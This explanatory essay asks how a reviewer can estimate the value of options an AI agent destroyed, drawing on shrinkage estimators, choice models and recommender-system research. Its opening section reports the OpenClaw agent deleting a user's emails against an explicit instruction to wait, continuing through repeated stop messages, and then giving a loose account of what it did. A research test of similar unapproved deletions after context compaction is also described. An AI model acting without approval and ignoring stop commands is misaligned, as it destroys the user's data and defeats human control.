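# Judging whether a lost option mattered to one person, using data from similar people

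## What it means to value an option a person never named

An AI agent is a program that acts on a person's behalf, with permission to do things such as send messages, edit files or spend money. During a task, it sometimes closes off something the person could still have done or kept but had never mentioned. Anyone who reviews the work then has to judge whether the loss mattered to that particular person. The person's wishes may not be on record, so the reviewer has to rely on what other people value, or on what a sensible person would have valued. Statisticians, designers of recommender systems, doctors and courts have each worked on a version of this problem.

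### The inbox incident of February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, had been using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to tidy a small "toy" inbox for weeks. In February 2026 she pointed it at a much larger inbox, which held her personal e-mail according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and ended her instruction with "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026).

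The agent started deleting anyway. One of Yue's screenshots shows a command to trash everything in the inbox older than February 15, roughly a week earlier, except messages on "my keep list". Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue sent one message asking what was going on and three telling the agent to stop. It continued until she ran to the Mac mini running it and killed the processes.

Yue's explanation was compaction, in which the software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary when a session nears the limit of how much text a language model can take in at once. She wrote that the summary lost her instruction to wait. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test modelled on the incident. The researchers gave an agent tools to list, read and delete e-mails, asked it to suggest deletions without acting, and compacted the session once it passed 100,000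 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A scripted message then told the agent to continue, without authorising any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted e-mails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the constraint. Yue's account is therefore plausible, though it may not be complete. She had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's configuration files, but she said she might have missed one, in a post quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

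The number of messages the agent deleted is less certain than the headlines suggest. The usual figure, "hundreds", comes from the agent's own reply when Yue confronted it, which Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* prints in full. A language model's reply is no substitute for a log, and this one combines messages the agent trashed with messages it only archived. Dataconomy gives "over 200" without a source. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) is more careful and records only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

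It is also unclear whether the loss was permanent. The commands in the screenshot act on Gmail, and according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*, a deleted message stays in the trash for 30 days, and the user can move it back during that time. After that, or if someone empties the trash sooner, it is permanently deleted. The press accounts do not report whether Yue restored her messages.

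The agent broke an instruction, which nobody disputes was a fault, and engineers can work on that fault directly. Wang and colleagues built an extractor that stores a user's constraints apart from the summary. It kept over 90% of them, against an average of 17% for the ordinary compaction methods they tested. But an extractor can keep only what the user said. Yue had told the agent to wait. In the posts that the press quotes, she had not said which messages she cared about, and it is unclear from the accounts what was on the "keep list" or who drew it up. A reviewer who wants to know how bad the evening was for her would have to work out which messages mattered. Some were surely junk, and a few may have been the only copy of something she would need in a year's time.

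One commenter on X thought the deletion was merely inconvenient for Yue compared with a shop losing its order database. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, wrote that the inbox "may only be of supreme importance to her". Neither had seen the messages, and both were guessing from what inboxes generally mean to people. That is a reasonable place to start, but it tells us little about what Yue's inbox meant to her.

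### Terms

An **agent** is an AI system that acts for a person, called the **principal**. Here, the principal is Yue. A person who does the same job as an agent is a human agent.

An **option** is something the principal could still choose to do, keep or obtain. A stored message counts because, while it exists, Yue can read it, answer it or use it as proof. A **foreclosed option** is one that an action has made unavailable or much harder to recover. In the inbox case, a trashed message was harder to recover for 30 days, because Yue had to know it was missing and search for it. On the thirty-first day it became unavailable without anyone doing anything further.

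An **unlisted option** is one the principal never named as something to keep, so there is no direct statement of its value. Most options are unlisted because nobody who hands over an inbox, a calendar or a bank account writes out everything they would mind losing, and a person who had to do so would gain little by delegating.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Designing for Doubt* that agents should ask users rather than guess, and that agents today ask too little because benchmarks reward finished tasks. They propose that an agent pause before an action when it lacks a required input, cannot confirm the state of things, or has no explicit approval for a high-impact step. They observe that an agent that fills such a gap with a guess makes a decision on the user's behalf. In their preliminary evaluation, across 144 scenarios and seven model families, such checks blocked 87.5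 to 91% of hazardous actions and allowed 75 to 92% of the authorised scenarios.

That would have helped Yue a good deal, but it would not have removed the question of value. Some harmful actions still get past the checks, and somebody has to decide beforehand which steps are "high-impact". Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian would leave this to a policy tied to particular tools, so that the model does not guess it from the wording of a request. Whoever writes that policy writes it for all users at once, and so must estimate what users in general would mind losing. This still relies on an estimate from other people, but the estimate is made earlier and is harder to see.

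Asking Yue afterwards is also difficult, because she would have to go through hundreds of items and remember that the unrecoverable ones had existed. A person can forget a letter entirely and still be harmed by not having it when a tax office asks for it.

### Three sources of evidence

A reviewer who cannot settle the matter by asking has three places to look.

One source of evidence is the principal's **own record**, meaning statements, past choices, habits and documents that come from the principal alone. It is the only evidence about the right person, but it usually includes little about the options a reviewer needs to judge. People tend not to mention what they take for granted, so silence about an option is weak evidence of indifference. Past choices reveal something only about options that have come up before. If Yue had never reopened any message from a certain sender, she might not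 care about that sender, or she might not have had a reason to reopen one yet. Parts of the record can also be lost before it reaches the reviewer. In the sessions that Wang and colleagues ran, the summary preserved the user's one explicit constraint in only 25 of 100 cases, so a reviewer who read only the summary would usually have concluded that the user had set no condition.

The second source is data from similar people. A reviewer can use it to form a **population prior**, a probability distribution over what a person values, estimated from other people before consulting the person's own record. For example, a mail provider might know how often users reopen messages more than a year old. There is plenty of such data for common options but hardly any for rare ones. The data also describe whoever was in the sample, and someone had to choose those people as the comparison. The group that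 a reviewer uses to judge one person is the **reference class**. Several reference classes may be defensible, such as all users of the mail service, all managers at technology companies, or all people who give an agent access to their e-mail, and they may give different answers. Even with a well-chosen group, an average can badly misdescribe an **idiosyncratic principal**, someone whose preferences are rare within that group.

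Statisticians routinely combine these two sources by **shrinkage**, which moves the estimate for one person toward the group average. The estimate moves further when there is less data about that person.

The third is a **reasonable-principal standard**, which judges an option by whether a reasonable person in the principal's position would have valued it. It is similar to the reasonable-person test in law, and a reviewer can apply it without data. Almost anyone would agree that a reasonable person keeps an unexpired contract and does not miss last month's discount codes. But someone must decide what counts as "reasonable", and without data they are likely to rely on their own experience. Even with better judges, the standard could miss cases where a person has good private reasons to treasure something that most reasonable people would throw away. Most hard cases depend on how much of the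 principal's private situation counts as "the principal's position", which the standard does not specify.

### Putting a number on the loss

When an option disappears, the principal loses the difference in value between that option and whatever they would do instead, not the option's whole value. These sources are supposed to estimate that difference. If a deleted message was the only copy of a lease, the next best choice may be to ask the landlord for another, and the loss is the trouble and risk of asking. If the principal would never have gone back to the message, the loss is zero, however important its subject.

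Nobody knows in advance which option the principal will turn out to want, so the value of a lost option is an expected loss. Write U₁, U₂ and so on for what each option turns out to be worth to the principal on the occasion of choice. Removing option i then costs

expected loss = E[best of all the U's] − E[best of the U's without Uᵢ].

If option i would have been the best option on a given occasion, the loss is the difference in value between it and the next-best option. Otherwise, the loss is zero.

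Applying this definition to data requires a model of choice, and the logit model is the simplest that works. It splits the value of option j into two parts, Uⱼ = vⱼ + εⱼ, where vⱼ is the part an observer can predict and εⱼ is everything else, such as the effects of mood and circumstance. The model assumes that the εⱼ are independent draws from one Gumbel distribution with scale 1/λ, which looks like a bell curve with a longer right tail.

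The parameter λ expresses how closely choices follow the predictable values. When λ is large, the person nearly always takes the option with the highest v, and when it is close to zero, they choose almost at random. If two options differ in v by 1/λ, the person takes the better one 73% of the time. The model also measures loss in units of 1/λ. If values are in dollars and 1/λ is $20, a loss of 0.5/λ is $10.

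The cost of losing an option follows in four steps.

1. Let S be the sum of exp(λvⱼ) over all options. The probability that the person chooses option i is p = exp(λvᵢ)/S.
2. The expected value of the best option is (ln S)/λ plus a constant that does not depend on the menu.
3. Taking option i away removes exp(λvᵢ), which equals pS, from the sum. What remains is (1 − p)S.
4. The expected loss is therefore [ln S − ln((1 − p)S)]/λ = −ln(1 − p)/λ.

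So a reviewer who knows λ and how likely a person was to choose the option can compute how much that person lost, on average, from its removal. The formula is attractive because data from other people can supply the probability of choice.

### The same take-up, very different losses

Suppose that 10% of people choose a certain option when they have the chance. This figure could describe either of two populations. In the first, everyone chooses the option with probability 10%. In the second, a tenth of the people choose it with probability 90% and the rest with probability 1.1%, so overall take-up is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 1.1%, or about 10%.

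| Invented population | Probability of choosing the option | Loss per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | 10% | 0.105/λ |
| Mixed: the devoted tenth | 90% | 2.30/λ |
| Mixed: the other nine tenths | 1.1% | 0.011/λ |
| Mixed: average over everyone | 10% | 0.24/λ |

A reviewer who knows only the take-up rate and assumes that people are alike will estimate the loss at 0.105/λ for everybody. In the mixed population, that is about 1/22 of the true loss for a devoted person and over nine times the true loss for anyone else. It is also less than half the true average loss. If λ is the same for everyone, variation between people can only raise the average loss above the figure implied by the take-up rate, because −ln(1 − p) rises ever more steeply as p approaches 1. The average loss has no upper limit. If the devoted tenth chose the option 99% of the time and the rest chose it correspondingly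 less often, take-up would still be 10%, but the average loss would be 0.46/λ.

One fact from the principal's own record can greatly change the expected loss or leave it unchanged, depending on how much people differ. Suppose the reviewer learns that the principal faced this choice once before and took the option. In the mixed population, this raises the probability that the principal is one of the devoted from 10% to 90%, and the expected loss from 0.24/λ to about 2.07/λ. In the uniform population, it changes nothing, because everyone has the same 10% chance of taking the option. The reviewer therefore needs data about other people to know how much weight to give one person's record.

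The formula assumes that the unpredictable parts of value are independent across options, which fails for close substitutes. If an inbox holds two copies of the same letter and the person would open each with probability 45%, the formula puts the loss of one copy at 0.60/λ, when the true loss is zero. The formula also assumes that when a rarely chosen option is the best one, it beats the next best by a modest margin, about 1/λ on average. This assumption fits poorly for a recovery code, a will or the only proof of a payment. People seldom use these, but when they do, the next best choice may be dreadful. The formula therefore understates the loss of such items even if everyone is alike, and an old inbox is likely to contain several. Finally, λ may differ from person to person, so the same probability of choice can correspond to different losses.

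Data from other people can still be useful. Without them, the reviewer of Yue's inbox would have only Yue's silence and a hunch. Whether the data improve on the hunch, and for which principals, depends on the group and how its members vary. People in several fields have had to find this out in practice, with batting averages, film ratings, treatment wishes and lost wages. For each of their methods, we can ask how much more accurate the estimate becomes when it draws on other people, whom it misjudges and how badly, and who decided which people count as similar.

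## Estimating many batting averages at once: who gains and who loses by pooling

Baseball statistics are a good test of estimates that use data from other people, because each estimate can be checked against the player's results for the rest of the season. A reviewer judging whether a deleted e-mail mattered can rarely check the answer this way.

A player's batting average is his hits divided by his at-bats, which are roughly his turns to hit. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (1975), Efron and Morris predicted how well 18 major-league players, each with 45 at-bats in the opening weeks of the 1970 season, would hit for the rest of it. They first used each player's own average so far as the prediction. They then moved that average toward the mean of all 18 players, using the James–Stein estimator, a rule that Charles Stein and his student Willard James had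 published in 1961.

The players had little in common beyond their job and their number of at-bats. The simplest form of the rule requires the same amount of data on everyone, so Efron and Morris used the players the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 at-bats on April 26 or May 3. They wanted Roberto Clemente of Pittsburgh in the sample because he was an unusually good hitter, and they expected the method to work less well for such a player.

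| Player | First 45 at-bats | Pooled estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Swoboda | .244 | .259 | .230 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .254 | .226 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

Pooling cut the total squared error across all 18 players by 71%, from 17.56 when each prediction used only the player's own average to 5.01. (In these units, luck over 45 at-bats adds about 1 per player.) The statistician John Tukey had told a meeting in 1972 that such methods would save no more than 10% in practical situations. But this is one small sample, and Efron and Morris themselves called the problem contrived, so the 71% is weak evidence of how much pooling would help elsewhere.

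The pooled estimate was closer to the truth than the player's own average for 15 of the 18 players. The exceptions were Clemente, Swoboda and Rodriguez. Clemente's own average was .054 too high, and his pooled estimate was .056 too low.

### Where the shrinkage factor comes from

A player's observed average, z, depends on both his true ability, μ, and luck. Let M be the mean ability in the group, A the variance of ability within it, and σ² the variance that luck adds. We can estimate the player's ability as M + b(z − M), where b is the weight on his observed average. The estimate equals his observed average when b = 1 and the group mean when b = 0. We can derive the best weight in three steps.

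1. Luck contributes b²σ² to the expected squared error. The pull toward the mean contributes (1 − b)²(μ − M)².
2. Averaged over everyone in the group, the second contribution is (1 − b)²A.
3. The sum b²σ² + (1 − b)²A is smallest when b = A/(A + σ²).

The weight on a person's own record is the fraction of the observed variance that comes from real differences between people. It rises from near 0 toward 1 as people differ more or the record gets longer.

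In practice nobody knows A. The James–Stein estimator infers it from the observed values, which vary by A + σ² in total. For the baseball data, Efron and Morris first transformed the averages to a scale on which luck has a variance of about 1 for every player. The estimate on that scale is

estimate for player i = X̄ + [1 − (k − 3)/V](Xᵢ − X̄),

where Xᵢ is the player's transformed average, X̄ is the mean of these, k is the number of players and V is the sum of the squared distances (Xᵢ − X̄)².

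If all 18 players had been equally good, luck alone would have given a V of about 17. The actual V was about 19, so their averages varied only slightly more than luck would explain. (k − 3)/V is therefore 0.791, and each player's own record gets a weight of only 0.209. The rest of the season supports this, since the standard deviation of the 18 averages fell from .070 after 45 at-bats to .038 over the remaining games.

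Efron and Morris also pooled records of unequal length, using rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The highest observed rate was 29% above the rate expected from the residents' ages, with a standard error of 30 percentage points, and pooling reduced the 29% to 3.5%. The next-highest rate was 21% above expected, but its standard error was only 4 points, and pooling reduced the 21% only to 19%.

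### Why unrelated people help

Clemente's hits change the estimate of Thurman Munson's ability, even though they have no effect on how Munson bats. Stigler (1990) explains why with an idea that Francis Galton had in the 1880s. Among players of a given ability, early averages centre on that ability. But a forecaster has to estimate ability from an early average. Players who are batting .400 after 45 at-bats are more likely to have been lucky than unlucky, so their abilities will average less than .400. Predicting ability from performance requires a different regression line from predicting performance from ability, and anyone who uses each player's own average as the estimate of his ability is using the wrong line. Estimating the right one requires data from the other players.

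Stigler's argument also explains why the method needs more than two people. With only one or two, a least-squares line passes through every point, so the two lines agree at those points and pooling cannot improve the estimates.

Pooling can lower the expected total error even when the quantities have no common cause. *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox* (Vassend, Sober and Fitelson) discusses an example in which someone includes the percentage of foreign cars in Chicago with the 18 batting averages. If a sample of Chicago cars is 40% foreign, the estimator pulls that figure down toward the mean of all 19 numbers, about 27%. If the person had instead recorded the 60% that were domestic, the estimator would have pulled that figure down too. The expected total error falls in either case, but the two estimates contradict each other, because the foreign and domestic shares would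 add up to less than 100%.

The mathematics is not evidence that a comparison group suits a particular person, because even an absurd group gives some improvement in the total. A relevant group gives a larger improvement, and a bound in Efron and Morris shows how much. Suppose there are 18 people and luck adds an error of 1 to each. If their true values have a standard deviation of 1, pooling cuts the expected total error from 18 to about 11 or less. If the standard deviation is 5, the total falls only to about 17.5.

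Vassend and colleagues report that Perlman and Chaudhuri reject shrinkage unless prior information singles out a point to shrink toward. That seems too strict if only the total error matters. Their view is more persuasive when the estimate will decide how a reviewer treats one person, because the choice of point then determines whether the reviewer thinks that person lost more or less.

### A guarantee about the total

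The theorem applies to three or more independent measurements, each normally distributed around its own true value, with the same known variance. Shrinking them toward any fixed point chosen in advance, using the James–Stein estimator, gives a lower expected total squared error than using the measurements themselves, whatever the true values are. Shrinking toward the group's own mean, as in the baseball study, requires at least four measurements.

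The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, by Efron, gives a short proof. For N measurements with a noise variance of 1, the expected total error of the raw measurements is N. After shrinkage it is

N − E[(N − 2)²/S],

where S is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and the chosen point. The subtracted term is always positive, so there is always some gain. It is small when S is large, which is why a widely scattered group gains little.

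"Expected" means averaged over luck, so pooling can still do worse in a particular season. The guarantee also covers only the total error. For any one person, pooling increases the expected error at some true values. Efron and Morris put the worst case at about k/4 times the error of the person's own record, and at 4.60 times for their 18 players. The danger is greatest when one person differs from a group whose other members are much alike, because the estimator then treats most of the observed differences as luck.

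Efron's chapter simulates such a case, in which nine people have true values between −0.81 and 1.89 and a tenth has a true value of 4. Over 1,000 runs, pooling reduced the average total error from 10.12 to 8.13. The average error fell for each of the nine, but rose from 1.08 to 2.04 for the tenth. Efron writes of protecting people like the tenth from the "tyranny of the majority".

### How far from the mean a person can be before pooling hurts

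Suppose the true values in a large population are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in each person's record also has a standard deviation of 1. The best weight on a person's own record is then 1/(1 + 1), or one half, so the estimate is halfway between that record and the population mean.

For a person whose true value is d units from the mean, halving the noise leaves a variance of 0.25. The pull toward the mean produces an average error of d/2, which adds 0.25d² when squared, so the expected squared error is 0.25 + 0.25d².

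| Distance from the mean (d) | Own record alone | Own record and group | Group mean alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1.73 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.50 | 9 |
| Average over the population | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

Pooling halves the average error, from 1 to 0.5. But for anyone more than √3 (about 1.73) units from the mean, their own record would have been a better estimate. These people make up about 8% of a normally distributed population. Their average error after pooling is 1.43, compared with 0.42 for everyone else.

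A reviewer cannot exempt the 8% from pooling, because their true values are unknown. Suppose someone's own record puts them 3 units from the average. In this population, people with that record have true values only 1.5 units from the average, on average, and the rest is luck. The expected squared error for these people is 2.75 using their own records and 0.5 using the pooled estimates. So pooling is more accurate on average even for people whose records look extreme, although it is less accurate for those whose true values are extreme.

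That conclusion depends on the normal distribution. If most people are close together and a few are very far from the rest, an extreme record is more likely to be genuine, and moving it halfway to the mean does more harm.

### Capping the move

Efron and Morris recommend a compromise called a limited translation estimator. It uses the pooled estimate but never moves more than a set distance from the person's own record. In one version for the baseball data, a limit of 0.68 standard deviations of luck reduced the worst expected error for any single player from 4.60 to 1.52 and kept 80% of the expected savings from pooling.

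The cap limits the expected error no matter how far someone is from the mean. For someone far from it, the estimate is their own record shifted by a fixed amount c, so the expected squared error is about 1 + c², or 1.46 when c = 0.68. Without a cap, a fixed weight produces an error that grows with the square of the distance. *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators* (Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester, 2009) shows the same pattern when the method is extended to several measurements per person. In the paper's example, giving up 10% of the average gain was enough to make the error level off.

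In the baseball data, the 0.68 cap moved Clemente's estimate from .290 to .351, close to his .346 average for the rest of the season. A looser cap, designed to keep 90% of the savings, put his estimate at .334. Its total error also happened to be lower than that of full pooling, about 4.5 against 5.01. The 0.68 cap had a total error of about 5.8.

Both caps made Munson's estimate worse. He had started the season at .178 and went on to hit .316. Full pooling had raised his estimate to .244, but the looser cap held it at .233 and the tighter one at .218. A cap improves the estimate for a person whose unusual record is accurate and worsens it for a person whose unusual record is a fluke. Forty-five at-bats were too few to tell which kind of record a player had. Efron and Morris had expected the cap to help Clemente because they knew how he had hit in other years, which gave them more evidence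 from his own record.

### When the person has no record at all

Efron and Morris estimated that the standard deviation of ability among their players was 0.514 times that of luck over 45 at-bats. The weight on a player's own record after n at-bats is therefore about n/(n + 170), which is 21% after 45 at-bats and 50% after 170. With no at-bats, the weight is zero and the estimate is the group mean.

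This is usually the case with an unlisted option, unless the principal once faced a choice about it. The reviewer can still report what the option is worth to the average member of the group, but that figure will be the same for every member.

When a person has no record of their own, the error from using the group mean depends on how much people differ. In the population with a spread of 1, the group mean has an average squared error of 1, the same as one noisy personal record. For a person 3 units from the mean, however, the squared error is 9, whereas pooling the mean with even one noisy record would have reduced it to 2.5 on average. A cap on how far the estimate can move from the person's own record doesn't help, because there is no such record.

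The baseball players were similar enough that the group mean predicted them well. Predicting each player's average from the mean of the other 17, and ignoring his own at-bats, gives a total squared error of about 6.1 on the figures in Efron and Morris. That is only a little worse than the 5.01 from pooling and far better than the 17.56 from the players' own averages. But the prediction for Clemente would have been .258, which is .088 below what he hit. Swoboda's, Rodriguez's and Alvis's own averages over 45 at-bats would also have been more accurate predictions. There is no reason to assume that people differ as little in what they want from an old inbox as these players did in hitting.

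A reviewer who knows something else about the person, such as age, can make a better estimate than the overall mean. Efron's *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives the example of a 55-year-old who wants to donate a kidney, but whose kidney function doctors cannot practically measure. They have scores for 157 healthy volunteers, and the scores tend to fall with age. The only volunteer aged exactly 55 scored −0.01, while a line fitted to all 157 scores gives −1.46 at that age. Efron writes that most statisticians would prefer the figure from the line, because a single volunteer is a poor guide even when the age matches.

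The prediction is still a group mean, now for people of the donor's age, so it cannot show whether this donor's kidneys are unusually good or bad for a man of 55. Efron says that learning from others always raises the question "Which others?", and we can't settle that with the James–Stein theorem or the fitted line. Age was an obvious basis for comparing kidneys. For an option that someone has never mentioned, the best available basis for comparing them with others may be how they have valued other things.

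## Recommender systems: inferring an unrated option from people with similar records

Recommender systems predict how much someone will like a film, song or product they have never rated. Many use **collaborative filtering**, which predicts a person's rating of an item from the ratings it received from people who rated other items similarly.

Collaborative filtering uses a table of ratings with a row for each person and a column for each item. Nearly all the cells are empty, and the method estimates what they would contain. *Leave No User Behind* (Li, Urbano and Hanjalic, 2021) used three such tables. The fullest, of Amazon videos, had ratings in only 0.43% of its cells. Its 5,130 people had rated about seven videos each, out of 1,685.

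### Neighbour methods

*GroupLens* (1994) describes an early system for recommending articles on internet discussion boards. The system was based on the assumption that readers who had agreed before would probably agree again. The invented ratings below show how such a method works.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | 5 | 1 | 3 | not rated |
| Person 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
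| Person 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

1. Compare the ratings of films A, B and C. Person 1's have a correlation of +1 with the principal's, and Person 2's a correlation of −1.
2. Both people gave those three films an average of 3. Person 1 rated film D two points above that average, and Person 2 rated it one point below.
3. Multiply each difference by the correlation, which gives 2 and 1. Divide their sum by 2, the total size of the correlations, to get 1.5.
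4. Add the principal's own average of 3. The predicted rating is 4.5.

The plain average for film D is 3.5, so using the principal's record raised the estimate by one point. Person 2's ratings helped as much as Person 1's, because someone who reliably disagrees with the principal is as informative as someone who reliably agrees.

Three shared films are far too few for a reliable correlation, though. In a table as empty as the one for Amazon videos, most pairs of people probably share none.

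### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation doesn't compare people in pairs. It gives each person a short list of weights and each item an equally long list of loadings, and predicts

rating = item average + (weight 1 × loading 1) + (weight 2 × loading 2) + …

A loading measures how much of a quality an item has, and a weight measures how much the person likes that quality. Nobody chooses the qualities in advance. According to Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, the qualities may be recognisable, such as quirkiness or depth of character, or may have no interpretation.

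Suppose a film has an average rating of 3.4 and loadings of (0.5, 1.0). For someone with weights of (0.9, −0.2), multiplying each weight by its loading gives 0.45 and −0.20. These add 0.25 to the average, so the prediction is 3.65. For someone with the opposite weights, the prediction is 3.15. The average, which is the same for everyone, makes up most of both predictions.

Fuller versions, such as the one in *Dynamic recommender system* (2012), also include a term for how generously each person rates. That term raises all of a person's predictions equally, so it can't show which of two options they would rather have kept.

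The weights and loadings are the numbers that best reproduce the ratings people gave. Finding them all at once is hard, but finding either set is easy if the other is fixed. The method in *Latent Geometry of Taste* (2026) therefore alternates between the two sets, solving for one while holding the other fixed.

Most versions also penalise large weights, which is a form of shrinkage. As with the batting averages, the fewer ratings someone has given, the closer the predictions for them stay to the average.

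For the Amazon videos, a model with two qualities can predict all 8.6 million cells from about 15,300 numbers. Koren and his co-authors wrote that such models had beaten neighbour methods in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings. Some reward models for language models use the same product of weights and loadings.

### Reaching an option the person never rated

Suppose a mail provider knew how much value many people placed on their old warranties, tax letters and leases. A principal has kept every warranty and tax letter, but she has never mentioned her lease or had reason to look at it again. If people who keep warranties and tax letters also tend to value their leases, her habits are evidence that she would miss hers.

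This inference needs three things:

- **Some record of her own.** Without it, her weights are zero and the estimate is the item average.
- **Other people who have valued leases.** Without them, leases have neither an average nor any loadings, and the method gives no estimate.
- **Tastes that vary together.** If the value people put on a lease has nothing to do with what else they value, its loadings are close to zero and everyone again gets the average.

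Even a good prediction only estimates what the lost option was worth. The loss also depends on how good the next-best option is. Matrix factorisation can help because it predicts ratings for the remaining options too, but a one-star gap has no fixed value in money or trouble.

### Items nobody else has rated

Engineers call the lack of data on a new person or item the cold-start problem. *Leveraging Deep Learning Techniques on Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that the system then has too little information to calculate similarity. A film has this problem for a few days after its release, but most personal letters have it permanently because only one person ever received them.

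A reviewer can get round this by assigning the letter to a category, such as "leases" or "letters from landlords". The choice of category can change the answer, just as the choice of reference class can. The category also leaves out details that may matter most, such as whether the principal had another copy. A model given the letter's text could use some of those details, but it would still have to learn from other people's letters how much they matter.

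### Ratings that are missing for a reason

People mostly rate things they chose or were offered. A simple model fitted to those ratings assumes that the missing ratings are missing at random. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, tested that assumption with listeners to LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. In 2006 they asked listeners to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, then compared these ratings with those the same people had given during normal use. Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer for the random songs.

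This was partly because listeners chose which songs to rate. Among 5,400 listeners, 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. Listeners could also steer their stations toward music they liked, so they probably heard few songs they hated.

Marlin and his co-authors used data from 400 of the listeners to estimate how likely a rating was to be in the database, depending on what the listener thought of the song. The probability was 1.4% for a one-star song, 1.1% for two stars, 2.7% for three, 6.3% for four and 22.5% for five. If a listener's true opinions were spread evenly from one to five stars, their average would be 3, but the average of the recorded ratings would be about 4.4.

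The researchers then trained a model on the self-chosen ratings and tested it on the random songs. The model sorted listeners into groups with similar tastes. Its lowest average error was 1.21 stars, which it reached with a single group, so sorting people by taste had not improved the predictions. When the researchers added their estimates of how likely each rating was to be recorded, the lowest error fell to 0.71 stars, with ten groups. This result comes from one music service and one kind of model, but it suggests that self-chosen ratings can hide most of the benefit of comparing people with similar tastes.

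The correction relied on ratings that listeners had not chosen to give. When the model learned the probabilities with the earlier estimates only as a guide, it still beat the uncorrected model, but its result was far from 0.71.

*Learning From Missing Data Using Selection Bias in Movie Recommendation* (Vernade and Cappé, 2015) similarly found that people were more likely to select films they rated highly. *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) sets out another remedy, which is to give more weight to the ratings that were least likely to be recorded. With the LaunchCast probabilities, each one-star rating would count about 71 times and each five-star rating about 4.4 times, which brings the average in the example back to 3. The method works only if the probabilities are roughly right, and it can't recover opinions that had no chance of being recorded.

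Listeners probably would not have much liked the songs they left unrated, so a correction learned from songs lowers the estimate for an option with no rating. This could mislead someone reviewing an inbox. People may not mention a letter because they all take it for granted, and the correction would then lower the letter's estimate when it should raise it.

### People who resemble no group

This literature calls people whose tastes match no group "grey sheep". Their ratings correlate little with anyone's, either positively or negatively, unlike those of people with consistently opposite tastes, such as Person 2. *Fulfilling the needs of gray-sheep users in recommender systems, a clustering solution* reports that grey sheep can reduce the whole system's accuracy, depending on the data, and that clustering can identify them.

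Matrix factorisation tends to miss rare tastes because it minimises the total error. Suppose one quality changes everyone's ratings by 0.2 stars, while another changes the ratings of 1% of people by a full star. Ignoring the first adds 0.04 to the average squared error, and ignoring the second adds only 0.01. A model with room for one quality will capture the first, although the second matters far more to the people it affects.

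How badly such people appear to fare depends on who counts as unusual. In *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, Liu, Weis and colleagues (2025) call people "niche" if the items they use are less popular, on average, than those the median person uses, so half of all users are niche by definition. The researchers hid some of each person's activity and measured recall, the share of hidden items that appeared among the system's top 20 suggestions.

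| Dataset (matrix factorisation) | Recall, everyone | Recall, niche users |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 0.39% | 0.22% |
| Yelp business reviews | 2.76% | 2.73% |
| Gowalla location check-ins | 9.76% | 12.01% |

Users who prefer unpopular items got much worse recommendations than average for books, about average ones for businesses, and better ones for places. People who go to obscure places may be easy to predict because they live near one another. A taste for unpopular things is therefore a poor sign that someone is so unusual that the system will misjudge them. Whether enough other people share the taste matters more.

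### Remedies and their cost to other users

Li, Urbano and Hanjalic instead grouped people by how badly an existing model, DeepCoNN, predicted their ratings. This captures misjudgement directly, but it puts people with rare tastes together with people who rate erratically. DeepCoNN uses each person's written reviews as well as their ratings. The researchers also trained it to keep enough information about each person to reconstruct the text of their reviews, hoping its predictions would then reflect what was unusual about that person.

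The table shows how much the change reduced the typical error, in stars. A negative number means that predictions got worse.

| Dataset | Best-predicted 10% | Next 40% | Next 40% | Worst-predicted 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | −0.004 | 0.026 | 0.027 | −0.031 |
| Music | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.011 | −0.017 |
| Beer | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.006 | −0.012 |

Predictions became slightly more accurate for the middle 80% of people; overall errors were 0.67 to 0.97 stars. The changes for the best-predicted tenth were too small to distinguish from chance. The worst-predicted tenth, who most needed the remedy, lost accuracy in all three datasets. The researchers thought this acceptable because hardly any form of collaborative filtering would work well for such people. That may be reasonable for choosing beer, but it would be harder to accept in a review of lost options, where a reviewer is most likely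 to misjudge these people's losses.

DeepCoNN, which uses the text of reviews, improved on plain matrix factorisation most for the people whom factorisation had served worst. On the researchers' measure, which averages the gains over the four groups, the benefit was about 7 to 45 times that of the added training goal. The two models differ in more than their use of text, but the result suggests that an unusual person benefits more from a fuller record of their own than from a fairer way of averaging other people's records.

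Liu and his co-authors gave extra weight to data from people who were both very active and niche. With matrix factorisation, this raised recall by an average of 20.1% for everyone and 23.0% for niche users, but with a stronger model overall recall rose only 1.2%. Helping niche users therefore need not make recommendations worse for others, although one remedy that re-ranked suggestions to favour less popular items cut average recall by 10.2%.

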